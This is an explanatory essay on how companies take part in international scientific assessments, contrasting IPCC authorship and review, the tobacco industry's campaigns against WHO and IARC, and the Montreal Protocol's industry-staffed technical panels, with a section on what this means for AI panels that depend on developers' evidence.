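# Industry participation in international scientific assessments: influence, capture and the use of AI developers' evidence

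## How scientific assessments are made and where companies take part

An international scientific assessment is a report for governments in which appointed experts review existing research on a question. They judge how far to trust it, then set out what researchers know and how sure they are. Governments use the findings in treaty talks and regulations, so the wording of a single sentence can matter a good deal to a company whose product it describes. Most of the argument over industry participation arises because a company with such a stake may also own data, or employ specialists, that the experts cannot easily do without.

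The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for international scientific assessments. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988. Its money comes from them, the UN climate convention and member governments, not from companies. Its three working groups write one volume each, covering the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions). A shorter synthesis report then combines the volumes. The panel is now working on its Seventh Assessment Report (AR7). Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while experts remain responsible for the evidence and the writing.

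### From scoping to approval

Work on an IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Under the panel's procedures (IPCC, 2018), governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the panel's elected leadership) nominate people for the meeting. Observer organisations may attend sessions but have no vote or drafting role. After the meeting, member governments decide whether to produce the report and set its scope, schedule and budget. They agreed the AR7 outlines in Hangzhou in February 2025 (IPCC, 2025).

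The schedule has been harder to agree on. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that in October 2026 governments failed to settle it for the sixth time in a row. They disagree over whether all three volumes should come out in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The timing matters because findings published after the stocktake cannot inform it. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in calling for the volumes on impacts and mitigation to come later. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia defends stance on climate reports amid COP31 fight* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia was still defending its position at the COP31 climate summit in November.

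Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members then nominate authors. The bureau of each working group selects from those lists, though it may add experts it knows from their publications. For AR7 the IPCC appointed 664 people from 111 countries out of a pool of nearly 4,000, or roughly one in six, according to the Climate Centre's *Red Cross Red Crescent joins author line-up for IPCC’s 7th global assessment* (2025). Future Earth, a research network, nominated 27 people, of whom five were selected, so its backing seems to have done little to improve their chances once they were nominated.

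The appointed experts hold different amounts of power:

- A *coordinating lead author* is responsible for a whole chapter.
- *Lead authors* work under the coordinating lead author and write the chapter's sections.
- *Review editors*, two to four per chapter, write nothing. They check that the authors have given every substantive comment proper consideration.

People outside the appointed team can also take part as *contributing authors* or *expert reviewers*. Contributing authors supply text, graphs or data, which the lead authors can edit or merge as they like. Expert reviewers comment on drafts but do not make decisions.

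IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed papers when drafting. They may also use reports from governments and industry, and even unpublished material, if they check its quality and give the IPCC's support staff a copy, which reviewers can ask to see. Personal communications of results do not count as sources, so a company cannot contribute a figure just by telling it to an author.

Drafts go through two main rounds of review, one by experts and one by experts and governments together. Experts volunteer as reviewers. For the physical science volume of AR7, the IPCC (2026) invited experts anywhere in the world to register for a first round running from 10 August to 2 October 2026. Reviewers must keep the drafts confidential. Once the report is final, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website, so a reviewer who pushes a weak point does so on the record,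 but the public can't see that record during the review.

Governments then *accept* the long chapters as a whole, but they *approve* line by line the summary for policymakers, the short version that ministers and journalists read. They consult the coordinating lead authors to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. After a chapter is accepted, authors may still make more than small edits to bring it into line with the summary, so wording that diplomats negotiated can end up in the chapter itself.

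### Where companies come in

A company has no seat of its own in any of this. It has at least six ways in all the same.

| Route | What the assessment gets | What the company can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominating or employing authors | Working knowledge of the industry | A hand in the drafting; credentials for its witnesses |
| Supplying unpublished data | Evidence that nobody else holds | Control over which results the authors see |
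| Reviewing drafts | Corrections from people who know the product | Softer wording; a higher standard of proof; early knowledge of findings |
| Observing meetings | Technical answers on the spot | Early knowledge of findings and of who objects to them |
| Funding research | More studies to weigh | A say in which questions researchers ask |
| Working through a friendly government | Political backing for the report | A voice in the outline, the schedule and the line-by-line approval |

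Authorship gives the most direct control over the text. A company can seek it through its home government or through a trade association, which can nominate authors if it qualifies as an observer organisation. In August 2025 the IPCC named Mustafa Babiker, an economist who has worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco for almost two decades, as a coordinating lead author. *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report* (Mathiesen, 2025) reports that the Saudi government had nominated him. The Guardian reviewed the biographies of 223 lead authors in the mitigation group and found 20 cases that raised conflict-of-interest concerns, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Pracownicy giganta naftowego piszą kluczowy raport klimatyczny* (2026). There are good reasons to include some authors from industry, since the work requires knowledge such as what it costs to run a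 refinery. But authorship is also valuable outside the report, because a court or a parliamentary committee will give more weight to a witness who wrote the chapter. The IPCC is evidently aware of this, since authors must declare whether they are giving expert testimony for a commercial body, and whether their IPCC work will bring them proprietary information or a competitive advantage.

When a company submits unpublished data, lead authors can check the quality of the studies they receive but cannot check any the company withheld. *Selective disclosure* means submitting the favourable results and withholding the others, so the evidence is misleading overall even though each submitted result is true.

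Review is the route where help and self-interest are hardest to tell apart. A reviewer might ask the authors to replace "shows" with "suggests", or to wait for a longer run of measurements before stating a conclusion. Such requests are often ordinary scientific caution. But IPCC authors attach a graded level of confidence to their findings, and a lower grade gives governments less reason to act. In leaked comments from 2021, Saudi Arabia and OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, tried to weaken a draft's conclusions, according to al-bab's *Climate change* (2021). Company staff can register as expert reviewers and do the same.

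Companies can still benefit legitimately from getting errors in an assessment corrected. If a draft misstates how a process works or gets an emissions figure wrong, the people who run the process are likely to notice first, and governments also benefit from the correction. The IPCC has a protocol through which outsiders can report factual errors after publication, but they cannot use it to reopen matters of judgement or introduce newer science.

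The main advantage observers get is early access to drafts. The IPCC sends them the revised draft of the synthesis report eight weeks before governments meet to approve it, which gives a trade association time to prepare a response or brief a delegation. Companies can also influence a report by funding research, years before the scoping meeting and without speaking to an author. An assessment weighs only existing research, so a company that pays for studies of one remedy and not another affects the evidence available for the report.

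Only governments take part in the final approval, so a company seeking influence at that stage benefits from having a sympathetic government. During the approval of the 2022 mitigation summary, Saudi delegates pressed for repeated references to carbon capture and for weaker language on closing down fossil fuel production, according to leaked accounts described by Truthout. Aramco is state-owned, so outsiders cannot easily separate the company's interests from the government's.

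### Influence and capture

Here, *influence* means any effect a participant has on an assessment, including a justified correction. *Capture* is influence by which a company or industry bends the assessment towards its own interest and away from what the evidence supports. People often treat the two as the same, which makes every contribution from industry look improper.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume on how special interests bend regulators, complain of exactly this habit. They want anyone who alleges capture to produce three things:

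1. a definition of the public interest, specific enough that someone could show it to be mistaken;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss argue that the fact that an industry benefits from a decision proves little about capture, because luck, mistakes or sound policy could produce the same benefit. Intent without a shift in policy is not enough either. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, since it would come to share the railroads' view. Generations of scholars have cited the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one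 interested observer expected them to.

The test needs adapting because an assessment panel does not regulate anyone. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that, for a US agency, one can look for the public interest in the statutes Congress has passed. The closest equivalent for a panel is its mandate, which for the IPCC is to assess the science on a comprehensive, objective, open and transparent basis. The public interest is then a report that states what the evidence supports, with the right degree of confidence, and capture is a move away from that.

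Suppose a reviewer who works for a gas company finds that a draft table counts the same pipeline leaks twice. The authors check, agree and halve the figure, which makes gas look better. Her motive may have been entirely commercial, but the correction moved the report towards the evidence, so by the test she influenced the report but did not capture it. If the authors had refused the correction because of her employer, they would have published a number they knew to be wrong.

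The example gets harder if she does this repeatedly. A draft might have ten errors of similar size, five overstating the harm from gas and five understating it. If she correctly reports only the overstatements, the draft ends up with half as many errors, but those left all favor her company, whereas before the errors roughly cancelled out. If she knew about the other five, this looks a lot like capture, even though everything she reported was true. The panel should still accept her corrections, but it also needs other reviewers who have a reason to look for the errors she didn't report.

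The same test also counts against some claims by the industry's critics. Mathiesen (2025) reported in *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body* that opponents of a proposal to make an Aramco employee an IPCC author called it "political capture" in June 2025. A Saudi spokesperson replied that the country engages constructively so that the reports reflect rigorous science. There was no finished text at that point, so nobody could have found a shift in it. The appointment created an opportunity for capture rather than capture itself, and that opportunity is a good reason for safeguards.

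Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the arrangement. A climate report with a few softened sentences would be a case of weak capture and would still be worth keeping. They concede that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases, but accept this because they think false alarms are currently far more common. This is harder for an assessment panel to accept, because the proof is usually in company files that the panel cannot open, and the report will be published long before anyone does. The test therefore works well for judging past episodes but poorly for deciding when to protect a report that is still being written.

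### Conflict of interest and bias

Panels therefore tend to act on what their experts stand to gain, which they can see in advance. The IPCC's conflict of interest policy (2024) defines a *conflict of interest* as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation. *Bias* is a strongly held point of view. An economist who has argued for twenty years that carbon capture will be cheap has a bias. If she also owns shares in a carbon capture firm, she has a conflict of interest, because she could gain directly from the chapter's conclusions.

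The distinction between bias and conflict of interest matters because the remedies differ. The IPCC handles bias by putting people with opposing views on the same team. This does not remove a financial stake, so the usual remedies for a conflict are selling the asset or *recusal*, which means withdrawing from the discussions and decisions the conflict affects. Applying the IPCC's policy does not involve judging a person's character or whether they could stay objective despite the conflict.

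The conflict-of-interest policy has gaps that a company could use. Only current interests count, so a pending job application is a conflict but a job that someone left last year generally is not. The policy covers the panel's leadership, its technical staff, the lead authors and the review editors, but not expert reviewers, so the gas company's reviewer would have nothing to declare. Much also depends on who applies the definition of a conflict. An IPCC committee said in March 2026 that it had found no conflicts among the AR7 authors, including Babiker.

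### Why the question matters for AI

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but people assessing the risks of AI often need developers' cooperation. A few companies build the most capable models and hold much of the information about them, including tests run before release, records of how people use the models, and studies by their own staff. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they see the rest only if the developer lets them. Oweke writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that industry also funds so much AI research that the field leans towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. Four of the forty experts on the UN's new scientific panel on AI have their main jobs at large US technology firms. An AI panel that excluded developers as strictly as some health bodies exclude tobacco companies would lose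 evidence it could not get elsewhere. But there are few independent measurements for checking developers' evidence if a panel relies on it freely, and the UN panel has less time for checking than the IPCC because it has to report every year rather than every six or seven years.

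## The case for keeping companies out: tobacco and the World Health Organization

Health bodies that exclude tobacco companies do so mainly because of the companies' incentives. If a company stands to lose money from a scientific finding, its staff will use whatever access they have to prevent or weaken it. They can do this without lying, for example by requesting one more study, which can easily pass for honest caution. *Tobacco industry tactics for resisting public health policy* (2000), an article in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (WHO), describes manufacturers who answer only to their shareholders and are "prepared to crush any obstacle" to selling more cigarettes. On this view, firmer chairing or more courteous behavior would not solve the problem, because the company and the panel want opposite results.

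Campaigners also distrust the industry's offers to cooperate. *Trust Us*, by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, argued that the companies claimed to have changed in order to head off real change, and should therefore have no part in crafting the solution. Some evidence supports this. In 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration commissioned a scientific assessment of supposedly less harmful tobacco products, while the industry was fighting in court over the agency's power to regulate it. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* reports that an internal Philip Morris presentation that year nonetheless called it "desirable to work with regulators" on open scientific questions. The company then had lawyers and consultants plan how it could get involved.

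This position is hard to test, because even good behaviour by the companies looks like a tactic. With most industries that would be a serious weakness, but outsiders can read the tobacco companies' plans and check the position against them.

### What the companies' own files contained

Lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal papers in the late 1990s. In 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, then WHO's Director-General, learned from an internal report that the papers contained signs of efforts to block tobacco policy and cut funding for tobacco control inside the UN. She appointed four outside experts to investigate, led by Thomas Zeltner, the head of Switzerland's public health office. They published their findings as the World Health Organization's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000).

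The committee's staff spent six months searching the companies' online databases and two document stores, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England. They searched by name, organisation and strategy, and collected just over 700 relevant documents. British American Tobacco (BAT) ran the Guildford store, opened it for six hours a day and took about eleven weeks to hand over copies. The committee also interviewed about a dozen people, mostly to understand particular documents.

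Philip Morris had the most elaborate plan. In November 1988 its senior executives met in Boca Raton, Florida, and listed 26 threats to the business, with WHO's tobacco programme at the top. Much of what the companies did was disguised lobbying. They funded and directed the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which claimed to speak for farmers, and used it to persuade delegates from poorer countries that tobacco control was a rich country's concern. They tried to cut WHO's budget for tobacco work and sought support from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to counter WHO's influence. They also paid scientists to do research, speak at conferences and lobby WHO's investigators without disclosing the companies' funding.

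The episode closest to capture of an assessment concerned pesticides. Growers used a group of fungicides called EBDCs on tobacco, and evidence was mounting in the 1980s that a breakdown product, ETU, causes cancer. A tobacco industry research body, CORESTA, hired Gaston Vettorazzi, a retired WHO pesticide official, to defend the fungicides. He went about it in this order:

1. In 1991 he wrote safety reviews, which tobacco industry scientists revised and edited.
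2. In 1992 CORESTA let him send the reviews to the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues, the UN expert group that sets safe intake levels. They went out under the name of a toxicology information centre, with no mention of CORESTA.
3. WHO's staff then asked him to serve as a temporary adviser to the same group. CORESTA paid him nearly $100,000 over two years to do it, and WHO did not know.
4. In November 1993 the group set a safe intake level for ETU. Its conclusions agreed with his reports and disagreed with those of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

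The committee could not establish that Vettorazzi had changed the outcome, because the expert group kept too little record of how it had reached its decision. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires intent, action and a shift that the action plausibly caused. Intent and action are plain here, but the third element is only suspected. WHO was also short of money, so it had little reason to ask an adviser who brought his own funding where he got it.

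The committee was fairly open about the limits of its evidence. The papers came from lawsuits about conduct in the United States, and few dated from after 1995. The committee took them largely at face value, which is risky because a consultant who wants his contract renewed has reason to exaggerate his achievements. In 1991, for example, a BAT employee wrote that Paul Dietrich, an American lawyer, had persuaded WHO's regional office for the Americas to drop tobacco from its priorities for the year. According to the files, Dietrich sat on one of the office's committees while billing BAT a monthly fee. An official at the office said Dietrich had no influence over tobacco policy, and Dietrich denied that the industry had ever paid him. WHO's budget files might have shown whether the companies had caused the tobacco programme to lose its outside funding, but many no longer existed and the rest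 were almost impossible to find.

The committee concluded from the number of attempts to influence WHO, some of them successful, that it was reasonable to believe the companies had done significant harm, though that harm might never be quantified. *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*, in the Northern Nevada Business Weekly, reported that Philip Morris and BAT rejected the accusations. They said WHO had misrepresented their past activities and that they hoped to work constructively with it. Thirteen years later, *Author Cites Persistent Tobacco Industry Attempts To Influence WHO* (Ngo, 2013) reported Zeltner's view that little had changed.

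A rule against tobacco companies does not exclude everyone who takes their money. The International Life Sciences Institute, a scientific body partly funded by food and drinks companies, had official relations with WHO as a non-governmental organisation. In 2001 WHO's tobacco staff produced evidence that the institute had also been receiving tobacco money. According to the BMJ's report, *WHO says tobacco industry “used” institute to undermine its policies* (2001), WHO alleged that the industry had helped pay for one of the institute's symposiums on smoking and had tried to influence the topics at another. Such an institute is harder to deal with than a front organisation, because most of its work has nothing to do with tobacco and its scientists may not know about the money.

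### The campaign against the second-hand smoke study

The best-documented case concerns a study that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer research body in Lyon, began in 1988 to find out whether other people's smoke causes lung cancer. It was a case-control study, in which researchers ask people who have a disease and similar people who don't about their past, then compare the two groups. Paolo Boffetta, who coordinated it, and his colleagues published the results as *Multicenter case-control study of exposure to environmental tobacco smoke and lung cancer* (1998). They had interviewed 650 patients and 1,542 people without the disease at 12 centres in seven European countries. None of those interviewed had smoked more than 400 cigarettes in their lives.

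Tobacco companies had seen the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1992 report on second-hand smoke lead to smoking restrictions in America, and feared that a study by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) would do the same in Europe. In 1993 Philip Morris set out to delay the study, affect the wording of its conclusions and limit regulators' use of it. It recruited five other manufacturers to a joint task force. *Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's second-hand smoke study* (Ong and Glantz, 2000) reports that IARC's study cost about $2 million over ten years, while Philip Morris planned to spend $2 million in a single year and up to $4 million on research.

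The task force first looked for a way to stop the study through IARC's budget. It examined the 16 countries that funded the agency, decided it had almost no chance of influencing them, and dropped the idea.

The industry did much better at getting information. The companies usually sent outside scientists to the investigators and rarely approached them directly. The investigators knew one of these scientists, Giuseppe Lojacono, as a colleague and former professor of public health, and learned that he worked for the industry only when his reports to Philip Morris became public. By 1995, a BAT document gave the preliminary relative risk as about 1.3. But some of the information was probably invented. One report described a meeting of investigators in Geneva in May 1994 that, according to Boffetta, never took place.

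The consultants also argued with the investigators about method. Their main point was that some people who call themselves non-smokers used to smoke, so a study might blame second-hand smoke for cancers caused by the patients' own smoking. This was a reasonable point, and an independent reviewer might well have raised it. The companies' purpose was to get IARC to lower its figures or, failing that, to convince the investigators that the study was too flawed to correct. Boffetta's team examined the argument, found that the error was likely to be very small and made no adjustment. Ong and Glantz pointed to an error in the other direction, which the industry had no reason to mention. Many of the "unexposed" people had also breathed some smoke, which would make the risk look smaller than it was. Boffetta agreed that this was possible.

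The companies also paid for their own research, including at least 15 studies of how much smoke people breathe. A similar American project shows how such research could mislead without any false measurements. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* found that the project's researchers had combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that didn't. This lowered the average exposure at work, making it look small next to exposure at home, and the industry could cite the result against workplace restrictions. The same data showed significant exposure at work when sorted differently.

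The companies' most ambitious idea was an international code of good practice for epidemiology under which governments would ignore any relative risk below 2. Almost all the research linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer would have failed that test. They dropped the plan when they realised that epidemiologists would never accept the threshold, and some in the industry worried that better studies would only hurt the companies.

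IARC gave the companies their best opportunity when it printed a short abstract of the results in its biennial report before the full paper came out, with no explanation and without warning WHO's tobacco staff. The companies had been preparing for the release for years and had held a rehearsal in 1996. BAT issued a press release saying the risk was either non-existent or too small to measure. On 8 March 1998 the Sunday Telegraph claimed that passive smoking doesn't cause cancer and accused WHO of withholding the study, and newspapers in several other countries ran similar stories. WHO replied the next day, but the claim kept circulating even after the full paper appeared in October.

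### Why the results did not show that there was no risk

The study's main results were these:

| Exposure to other people's smoke | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a spouse | 1.16 | 0.93–1.44 |
| At work | 1.17 | 0.94–1.45 |
| In childhood | 0.78 | 0.64–0.96 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between exposed and unexposed people. For a disease as rare as lung cancer in non-smokers it is close to the relative risk, so 1.16 means a risk about 16% higher. The confidence interval allows for chance. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. (This assumes that the study has no other flaws.)

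For spouses, the study's best estimate was an increase of 16%. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with living with a smoker having no effect, but also with an increase of as much as 44%. An increase of about 35% fits the data as well as no increase, because the two are equally far from 1.16 on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios. BAT presented no increase as the finding, when it was only one of the values compatible with the data.

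The study was also too small to settle the question. If living with a smoker really does raise the risk by 16%, the width of its confidence interval implies that a study of this size would produce an interval excluding 1 only about one time in four. The "negative" result the newspapers reported was therefore the most likely result even if the risk was real. With a little over twice as many people, the same odds ratio would have been statistically significant.

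The confidence interval for childhood exposure lies entirely below 1, so anyone who dismisses the spouse result as not significant ought to accept that growing up with smokers protects against lung cancer, which hardly anyone believes. The childhood result could easily be due to chance, since the researchers made several comparisons, or to people misremembering their childhoods. Boffetta's team also found only weak evidence that risk rose with the amount of exposure. WHO headed its press release "Passive smoking does cause lung cancer, do not let them fool you", which was more than this study could show on its own.

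WHO was right about the evidence as a whole. By March 1999 there were 40 studies with usable figures, according to the meta-analysis *Exposure to environmental tobacco smoke and the risk of lung cancer*. Pooling many studies gives a much narrower confidence interval than any single study does. In 2002 an IARC working group classified second-hand smoke as carcinogenic to humans, the agency's highest category. It estimated that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by about 20% for women and 30% for men. The 1998 estimate of 16% was close to these figures and, if anything, a little low.

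The episode supports exclusion less clearly than campaigners tend to admit. The companies had no seat on the study and failed to change any of its figures, which suggests that independence protected the text. They did their damage through the press, which no membership rule could have prevented. Their inside contacts mostly gave them time to prepare, and IARC could have reduced that time by keeping early results confidential and publishing everything at once. The Zeltner committee recommended that IARC consider both measures.

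### Article 5.3

In 2003, governments turned the argument into law by adopting a treaty, the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. Guidelines agreed by the treaty's members in 2008 are based on the principle that the industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. They recommend that governments meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, hold those meetings in public where possible, and refuse partnerships and industry-drafted policies. They also recommend treating state-owned tobacco companies like any other, which is much stricter than the IPCC's approach to Saudi Aramco.

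The guidelines remain the standard in 2026, and the treaty has more than 180 parties. The guidelines advise governments on how to carry out a binding duty, so a government that ignores a particular recommendation has not necessarily broken the treaty. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

Article 5.3 covers only how governments make policy. It sets no rules on whom scientific panels appoint or what they read. Although the treaty's exclusion rules are the strictest in public health, companies must still supply evidence. Under Article 10, governments require manufacturers to disclose what is in their products and what the smoke contains, and the guidelines also call for reports on marketing and lobbying.

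Some scientists have gone further and refused tobacco-funded evidence. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* (Iso, Matsuo and colleagues, 2018) announced that the journal would no longer consider research with tobacco funding. Such a policy does fairly little harm at a journal, because researchers can submit elsewhere. It would do more harm on an assessment panel, which is supposed to weigh all the evidence and would have to ignore a sound experiment because of who paid for it.

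### The new chemicals panel

The argument for keeping companies out is also relevant beyond tobacco. In June 2025, governments founded the UN's newest scientific panel, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution, to do for pollution roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Companies make and sell many of the substances it will assess, so its members face the problem the WHO faced with tobacco companies, but across dozens of industries at once.

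A group of scientists argued for strict rules in *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution*, written while governments were still negotiating over the panel. They reviewed the tactics industries have used to manufacture doubt, and rejected the claim that chemical companies should take part directly because they hold essential data. They also proposed an independent auditor to check that the panel follows its own conflict of interest rules and that its reports represent the evidence fairly.

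Governments have accepted that the panel needs a conflict of interest policy but have been slow to agree on one. They had a paper on the subject by December 2023. When they founded the panel, they forwarded a draft policy to its first session, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). That session, held in Geneva in February 2026, ended without fully completing any of its expected deliverables (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, complained in *Science-Policy Panel Talks Close, with Little Talk of Science or Policy* (2026) that procedure had taken up almost the whole week, and called for strong conflict of interest rules. The panel therefore started with a draft policy on individual experts' interests and no agreed equivalent of Article 5.3.

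### Is tobacco a special case?

The obvious objection is that health bodies could exclude tobacco companies because they didn't need them. Cigarettes were on sale everywhere, and millions of people lived with smokers. IARC's researchers needed hospitals, controls and a questionnaire, but nothing from Philip Morris. On this argument, a panel that excludes an industry holding data nobody else can collect will know less.

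Philip Morris held important data on second-hand smoke at INBIFO, a German laboratory it had bought through a Swiss subsidiary. In 1982 scientists there compared rats that breathed mainstream smoke, which the smoker inhales, with rats that breathed sidestream smoke, which drifts off the burning tip and makes up most of second-hand smoke. They estimated that mainstream smoke would have to be about three times as concentrated to produce equally strong reactions. The laboratory wrote more than 800 reports on sidestream smoke between 1981 and 1989, but appears to have published no papers on it until 1994. Epidemiologists at IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, could not have run experiments like these on people. Philip Morris kept this much stronger evidence in its files while its consultants lectured them about the weaknesses of questionnaires.

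Lawsuits brought out the most important data years later, after contact with the industry had failed to do so. Defenders of exclusion can fairly say that a seat on a panel gives a company no new reason to reveal results that would hurt it. The European Environment Agency, in its study of late lessons from early warnings, found that other corporate interests share the tobacco industry's methods.

Scientists established the dangers of second-hand smoke without INBIFO's reports because there were exposed people to study. Nobody has yet been exposed to a chemical that is not on the market or an AI model that its developer has not released, so the company's own tests may be the only evidence. Excluding the company's data would then do real harm. But a panel can exclude a company's staff and still use its data, and the tobacco treaty excludes only the staff. Governments can compel disclosure by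 law, whereas a UN panel generally has to ask, and a company might demand a seat in return. Even if the panel agreed, the tobacco record gives little reason to think that it would get the damaging results.

We can also learn little from the tobacco cases about the need for knowledge that nobody has written down. WHO did not need a cigarette engineer to judge whether people could live without cigarettes, but a panel assessing whether a factory can replace a dangerous chemical within three years may well need the person who runs the factory.

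## The case for seating company experts: the ozone treaty's technical panels

People who run factories know things that no journal has published, such as which seals leak when a chemical changes or how long a new production line takes to install. Without them, a panel has to guess or rely on what their employers' lobbyists choose to tell it. Supporters of inclusion want these people on the panel, where other experts can question them. Supporters also expect a company to accept a conclusion more readily if its own expert helped to reach it.

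The best evidence for this view comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. Edward Parson, who wrote the treaty history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), set out the argument in "The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change," published in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

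Parson starts with a failure in 1979, when the Rand Corporation and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences separately studied how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs. Rand concluded that the country could cut at most 25% at any price, and the Academy's committee put the limit at 50%. People who wanted deeper cuts didn't have the technical knowledge to dispute these limits. By 2002 the treaty's members had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%, and a technical panel full of company experts had often told them they could cut further and faster than they had thought.

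Both of the 1979 studies drew on surveys and interviews with companies, and the Academy's committee had a few industry members. The studies still went wrong because the companies had no reason to help. Any cut they admitted was feasible might have become law. The 1987 treaty changed this by requiring a 50% cut in CFCs. Companies that depended on CFCs now had to learn to manage with less, and the panel was a good place to find out how.

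### Who sits on the panels and what they do

Article 6 of the treaty, as quoted in a United Nations review of the panels, obliges governments to reassess the controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. One of these, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, assesses whether substitutes exist, how well they work and what they cost. Its founding co-chair was Stephen Andersen, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and, according to the biographical note in a paper by Andersen and Sherman, a former environmental activist. The panel now has 21 members and oversees five technical options committees, which do most of the detailed work. More than 150 people serve on them, all unpaid.

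Some of these committees draw most of their members from companies, consultancies and industry bodies, an arrangement with no equivalent in tobacco control. In the membership lists that the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026) published in May, these groups account for 16 of the 19 members of the foams committee, including people from Dow, DuPont and Huntsman. They account for 12 of 20 on fire suppression, but only 2 of 15 on methyl bromide, a pesticide. One co-chair of the medical and chemicals committee is a senior manager at AGC, which makes both controlled chemicals and their substitutes, according to his declaration in the UN Environment Programme's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*.

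A question usually passes through four stages:

1. Governments adopt a decision asking for an answer, for instance on how long the world's stock of a fire-fighting gas will last.
2. The relevant committee drafts a report by consensus and records any minority view.
3. The panel reviews the report and may attach comments, but can correct only editorial or factual errors, and only with the agreement of the committee's chairs.
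4. A working group of governments discusses the report in the middle of the year, and the annual Meeting of the Parties decides what to do.

Governments control the panel's questions and make the decisions, but they never negotiate its text line by line, as they do with an IPCC summary. The panel may make recommendations only when governments ask for them, and it may not evaluate policy. Its findings can still have legal effects quite quickly, because a two-thirds majority of governments can tighten the controls on a chemical that the treaty already covers.

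UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, which governments adopted in 2012, contains the current safeguards. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from an employer. Every year they disclose their interests and who pays for their participation. One member from the fire engineering firm Jensen Hughes has declared to UNEP funding from the US government and an industry coalition whose recent contributors included BP's and ConocoPhillips's Alaskan businesses. Members may leave commercial secrets out of their declarations, but they must then take no part in any discussion or decision on related topics.

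Panel members must disclose that they work for an interested company, but this doesn't automatically disqualify them. If a member has a conflict of interest, the panel can exclude them from decisions only or from the discussion as well. In both cases, colleagues can still ask them questions. This is sensible because the panel can use the member's knowledge without letting them decide the conclusion. The rules are weaker on openness. The committees admit no observers and keep their drafts confidential, so outsiders can't read the arguments afterwards as they can with an IPCC report.

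Parson doesn't think disclosure and good character were enough. The organisers also chose people who understood each other's work but had different interests. Companies selling substitutes wanted a fast phase-out, while companies using CFCs would bear the cost if it came too fast. An engineer who exaggerated how well her firm's new solvent worked would do so in front of a competitor and several potential customers.

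The organisers also excluded companies that produced CFCs, because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction. These companies were not admitted until 1990, when the first assessment was over. (According to other accounts, the ban covered only the main panel, and producers could join the committees.) The panel's early success is therefore better evidence for seating a dangerous industry's customers than for seating the industry itself.

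### How fire engineers did without new halon

Halons are gases that put out fires without soaking or corroding what they protect, which made them popular for computer rooms, ships and aircraft. They contain bromine, which destroys ozone about 40 times as fast as the chlorine in CFCs. The fire protection industry had no equally good substitute, so company experts seemed likely to defend the continued use of halons.

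At first, the halons committee could not agree on a full phase-out and proposed a 60% cut in production. Yet industrialised countries ended halon production by the end of 1993, before they ended production of CFCs. Parson's history, as quoted by Gareau (2010) in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, explains how. Only a small fraction of the halon that people bought was ever used on a serious fire. Much of the rest escaped in tests, training and accidental discharges. The engineers who installed and serviced the systems knew this, but a chemist looking for a replacement gas could easily have missed it.

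Suppose a country buys 100 tonnes of halon a year, uses only 10 of them to fight fires, and has another 300 tonnes in cylinders. If building owners test whether a room is airtight with a fan instead of filling it with halon, and technicians recover the gas from old systems, the country needs only 10 tonnes a year. Its existing stock will last thirty years without new production. Industrialised countries did much the same on a larger scale and gained decades to look for substitutes.

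Scientists can also check the committee's figures independently by measuring halon in the atmosphere, and its model of emissions still matches their measurements through 2024. If the committee's members had badly understated how much was leaking, the measurements would have exceeded the model's estimates.

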